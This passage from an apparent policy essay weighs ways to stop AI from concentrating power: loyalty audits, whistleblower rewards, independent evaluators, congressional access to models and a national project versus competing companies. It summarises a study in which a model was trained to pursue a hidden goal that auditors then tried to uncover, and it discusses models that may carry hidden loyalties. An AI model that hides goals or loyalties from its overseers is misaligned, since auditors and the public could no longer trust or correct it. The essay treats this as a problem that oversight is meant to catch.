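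Forethought also recommends preventing any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. Similarly, one officer on an American nuclear missile crew can't launch a missile alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, so the rule restrains the crew much more than the president.

Auditors could look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's behaviour, its training data and the code used to train it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth team failed. It could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, without inspecting its training data or internal workings.

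The experiment suggests that audits can work if auditors get thorough access. But those auditors did not face a chief executive who controlled the records and had superhuman AI to help hide the evidence. Thorough access also gives more people a chance to steal the model. And an audit covers only the version the auditors saw, so somebody has to check that the army installs that version.

### Helping people find out

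Compulsory incident reporting works only if companies notice a breach and recognise that it is serious. Protecting employees who speak out gives officials another source of information.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, suggests that rewards help as well. They studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. This is probably because the government pays for much of American healthcare, and American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers. But in 82 per cent of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities as a result.

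If protection and rewards raised each employee's chance of reporting a hidden problem from the 2 per cent in the earlier example to 6 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten would report it would rise from about 18 per cent to about 46 per cent. A dangerous AI test may not cost the government any money, so the rewards would have to come from fines. Employees also need a safe way to disclose secrets, because a public leak about a dangerous model could help criminals. Congress could give them a confidential channel to regulators and to committee staff from both parties, since reporting only to the executive would be little use if the executive were responsible for the problem.

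Independent evaluators could inspect an AI company without waiting for a complaint. In September, Altman called the idea of committing to them "great", according to CBS News. Abdul for U.S. Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026) argues that AI companies shouldn't test their own products because the country doesn't let drug companies do so, but drug companies organise and pay for most trials of their products, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews the results. Nuclear power is a closer model for placing evaluators inside companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating American nuclear plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they stay independent.

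Whether evaluators report honestly can depend heavily on who chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI company that hires its own evaluators creates the same conflict of interest, although testing whether an AI system can plan a cyber attack is much harder than measuring smoke.

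Most of the tests and institutions needed for frontier AI don't exist yet. OpenAI has proposed national rules that would override state laws, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the proposal for describing this preemption in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that everything else depends on. If Congress enacted the preemption first, it could remove state oversight years before a national replacement worked.

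Legislatures also need their own experts and access to the strongest models. Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim want a safety board with access to models before release, but it would sit in the Commerce Department, which is part of the executive branch. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 partly to avoid relying on the president's budget figures. A similar office for AI with 60 specialists, each costing $400,000 a year, would need $24 million a year for staff, plus money for computing. The staff cost would be close to the final annual budget of the former Office of Technology Assessment.

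Congress's access to AI models must also be hard to withdraw, so the executive shouldn't arrange the contract. A copy of the model on Congress's own computers would be safer from interference but easier for a foreign government to steal. As a compromise, Congress could contract directly with at least two developers, with a guaranteed period of notice before either could end the service.

### Wider access and dangerous capabilities

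Giving more people access to strong AI makes it harder for a small group to surprise everyone else, but it also gives the technology to people who would use it to kill. Suppose one person in a million would use a new model to attempt a catastrophic attack. If 20 million people downloaded it, about 20 of them would attempt one. If only 20 institutions with 1,000 users each had access, the chance that any user would attempt one would be about 2 per cent, even without vetting.

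The 20 institutions could still provide much of the check on those in power. Courts could use the model to examine government evidence, a legislature could investigate a ministry, and state governments, universities and newspapers could look for bias in the AI that everyone else uses. Forethought similarly recommends sharing AI capabilities with several independent parties. The main weakness is that somebody must choose the institutions. If the president or the developer chose them, they might leave out the critics most likely to expose wrongdoing. A law could guarantee places for the opposition party, the courts and the states, and let an independent panel choose the rest.

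Open weights let ordinary people develop their own systems and escape a supplier's terms, which access limited in this way would not. But they also let anyone modify a model so that it no longer refuses to break the law. The case for releasing weights is therefore strongest for models that testers have found unable to help much with biological or cyber attacks. For more dangerous models, developers could give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Early access also prolongs the developer's lead, so the law could set a fixed limit on the delay before wider release and allow an extension only if an outside evaluator agreed.

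### One national project or several companies

If AI becomes extremely dangerous, a government might want to bring frontier development into a single national project, or let several companies compete under close supervision.

| Danger | One national project | Several supervised companies |
|---|---|---|
| A company leader seizes power | Unlikely, since no private owner controls the best AI | Possible, though rivals and the state may notice |
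| A head of government seizes power | Easier, with one chain of command to control | Harder, if some companies refuse and the others can't replace them |
| Developers neglect safety to win a race | The domestic race ends, but foreign rivals remain | The race continues unless rules restrain it |
| Spies or criminals steal a model | One well-guarded target, holding the best model | More targets, probably with uneven security |
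| The public doesn't learn of a failure | More likely if the project is secret | Less likely, with more staff, rivals and customers to notice |

Spreading advanced AI across several companies gives thieves more targets. If each of five companies had an independent 10 per cent chance of having its best model stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 41 per cent. A single national project with twice their level of protection would have a 5 per cent chance. But a secret project is not necessarily secure. The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from almost all of Congress, and Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed designs for the bomb to the Soviet Union.

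After World War II, Congress tried to keep control of atomic energy by creating a joint committee, which the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". The committee had expert staff and unusual influence over policy, so secrecy doesn't have to exclude the legislature. But it also became a strong supporter of the nuclear industry, which shows that a committee overseeing only one project can become too attached to it. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

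Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other dangers. That seems right, because a national project would mostly remove the danger from company leaders but would give more power to heads of government, who already have an army and a police force. It would make sense only if the risk of theft or a catastrophic accident were too great for even well-supervised companies to manage. In that case, the project would need safeguards before it started, because those running it would have good reason to resist them afterwards.

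Supervision can also give the executive too much power. According to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'*, El-Sayed's October plan includes a Cabinet-level agency that could inspect AI labs, block releases and order a shutdown. A president can normally dismiss the head of such an agency, and might threaten to shut down a company that refused to help with surveillance.

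An agency that could stop dangerous work by AI models, but not use the models itself, would not command an AI workforce. Congress could limit the threat further by requiring written reasons, a quick court review and a report to both parties' committee leaders whenever the agency ordered a shutdown. Shutdown orders would also need to expire unless the agency renewed them with new evidence. These steps might delay action in a real emergency, so the agency would have to be able to stop a system first and defend the decision within days.

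### What helps with both dispersal and safety

Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, independent evaluators and audits of AI systems for hidden loyalties help prevent both accidents and concentrated power, because the same records can expose a dangerous accident or an attempt to seize power. Legislative expertise also helps with both, if staff can keep secrets. AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders reduce misuse by both rulers and criminals. Most of the market rules do more to disperse power than to improve safety, and stronger competition could worsen a race to build advanced AI. Public ownership might help with either problem, depending on who votes the shares.

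Evidence from other industries is strongest for paying auditors independently, which has been tested in a randomised experiment, and fairly good for rewarding whistleblowers. Resident inspectors, structural separation and number portability have long been used, but in industries that changed more slowly than AI. Nobody has tested law-following AI or loyalty audits against a determined ruler, so governments should not rely on either alone.

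Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback. Narechania and Sitaraman cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which lawmakers know too little about a technology to regulate it early, and by the time they understand it, the industry is powerful enough to resist. Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he disagrees with, according to The Business Times, which makes new national rules difficult before 2029. But congressional committees can hire technical staff with their existing budgets, and developers can give outside auditors access without waiting for a law.
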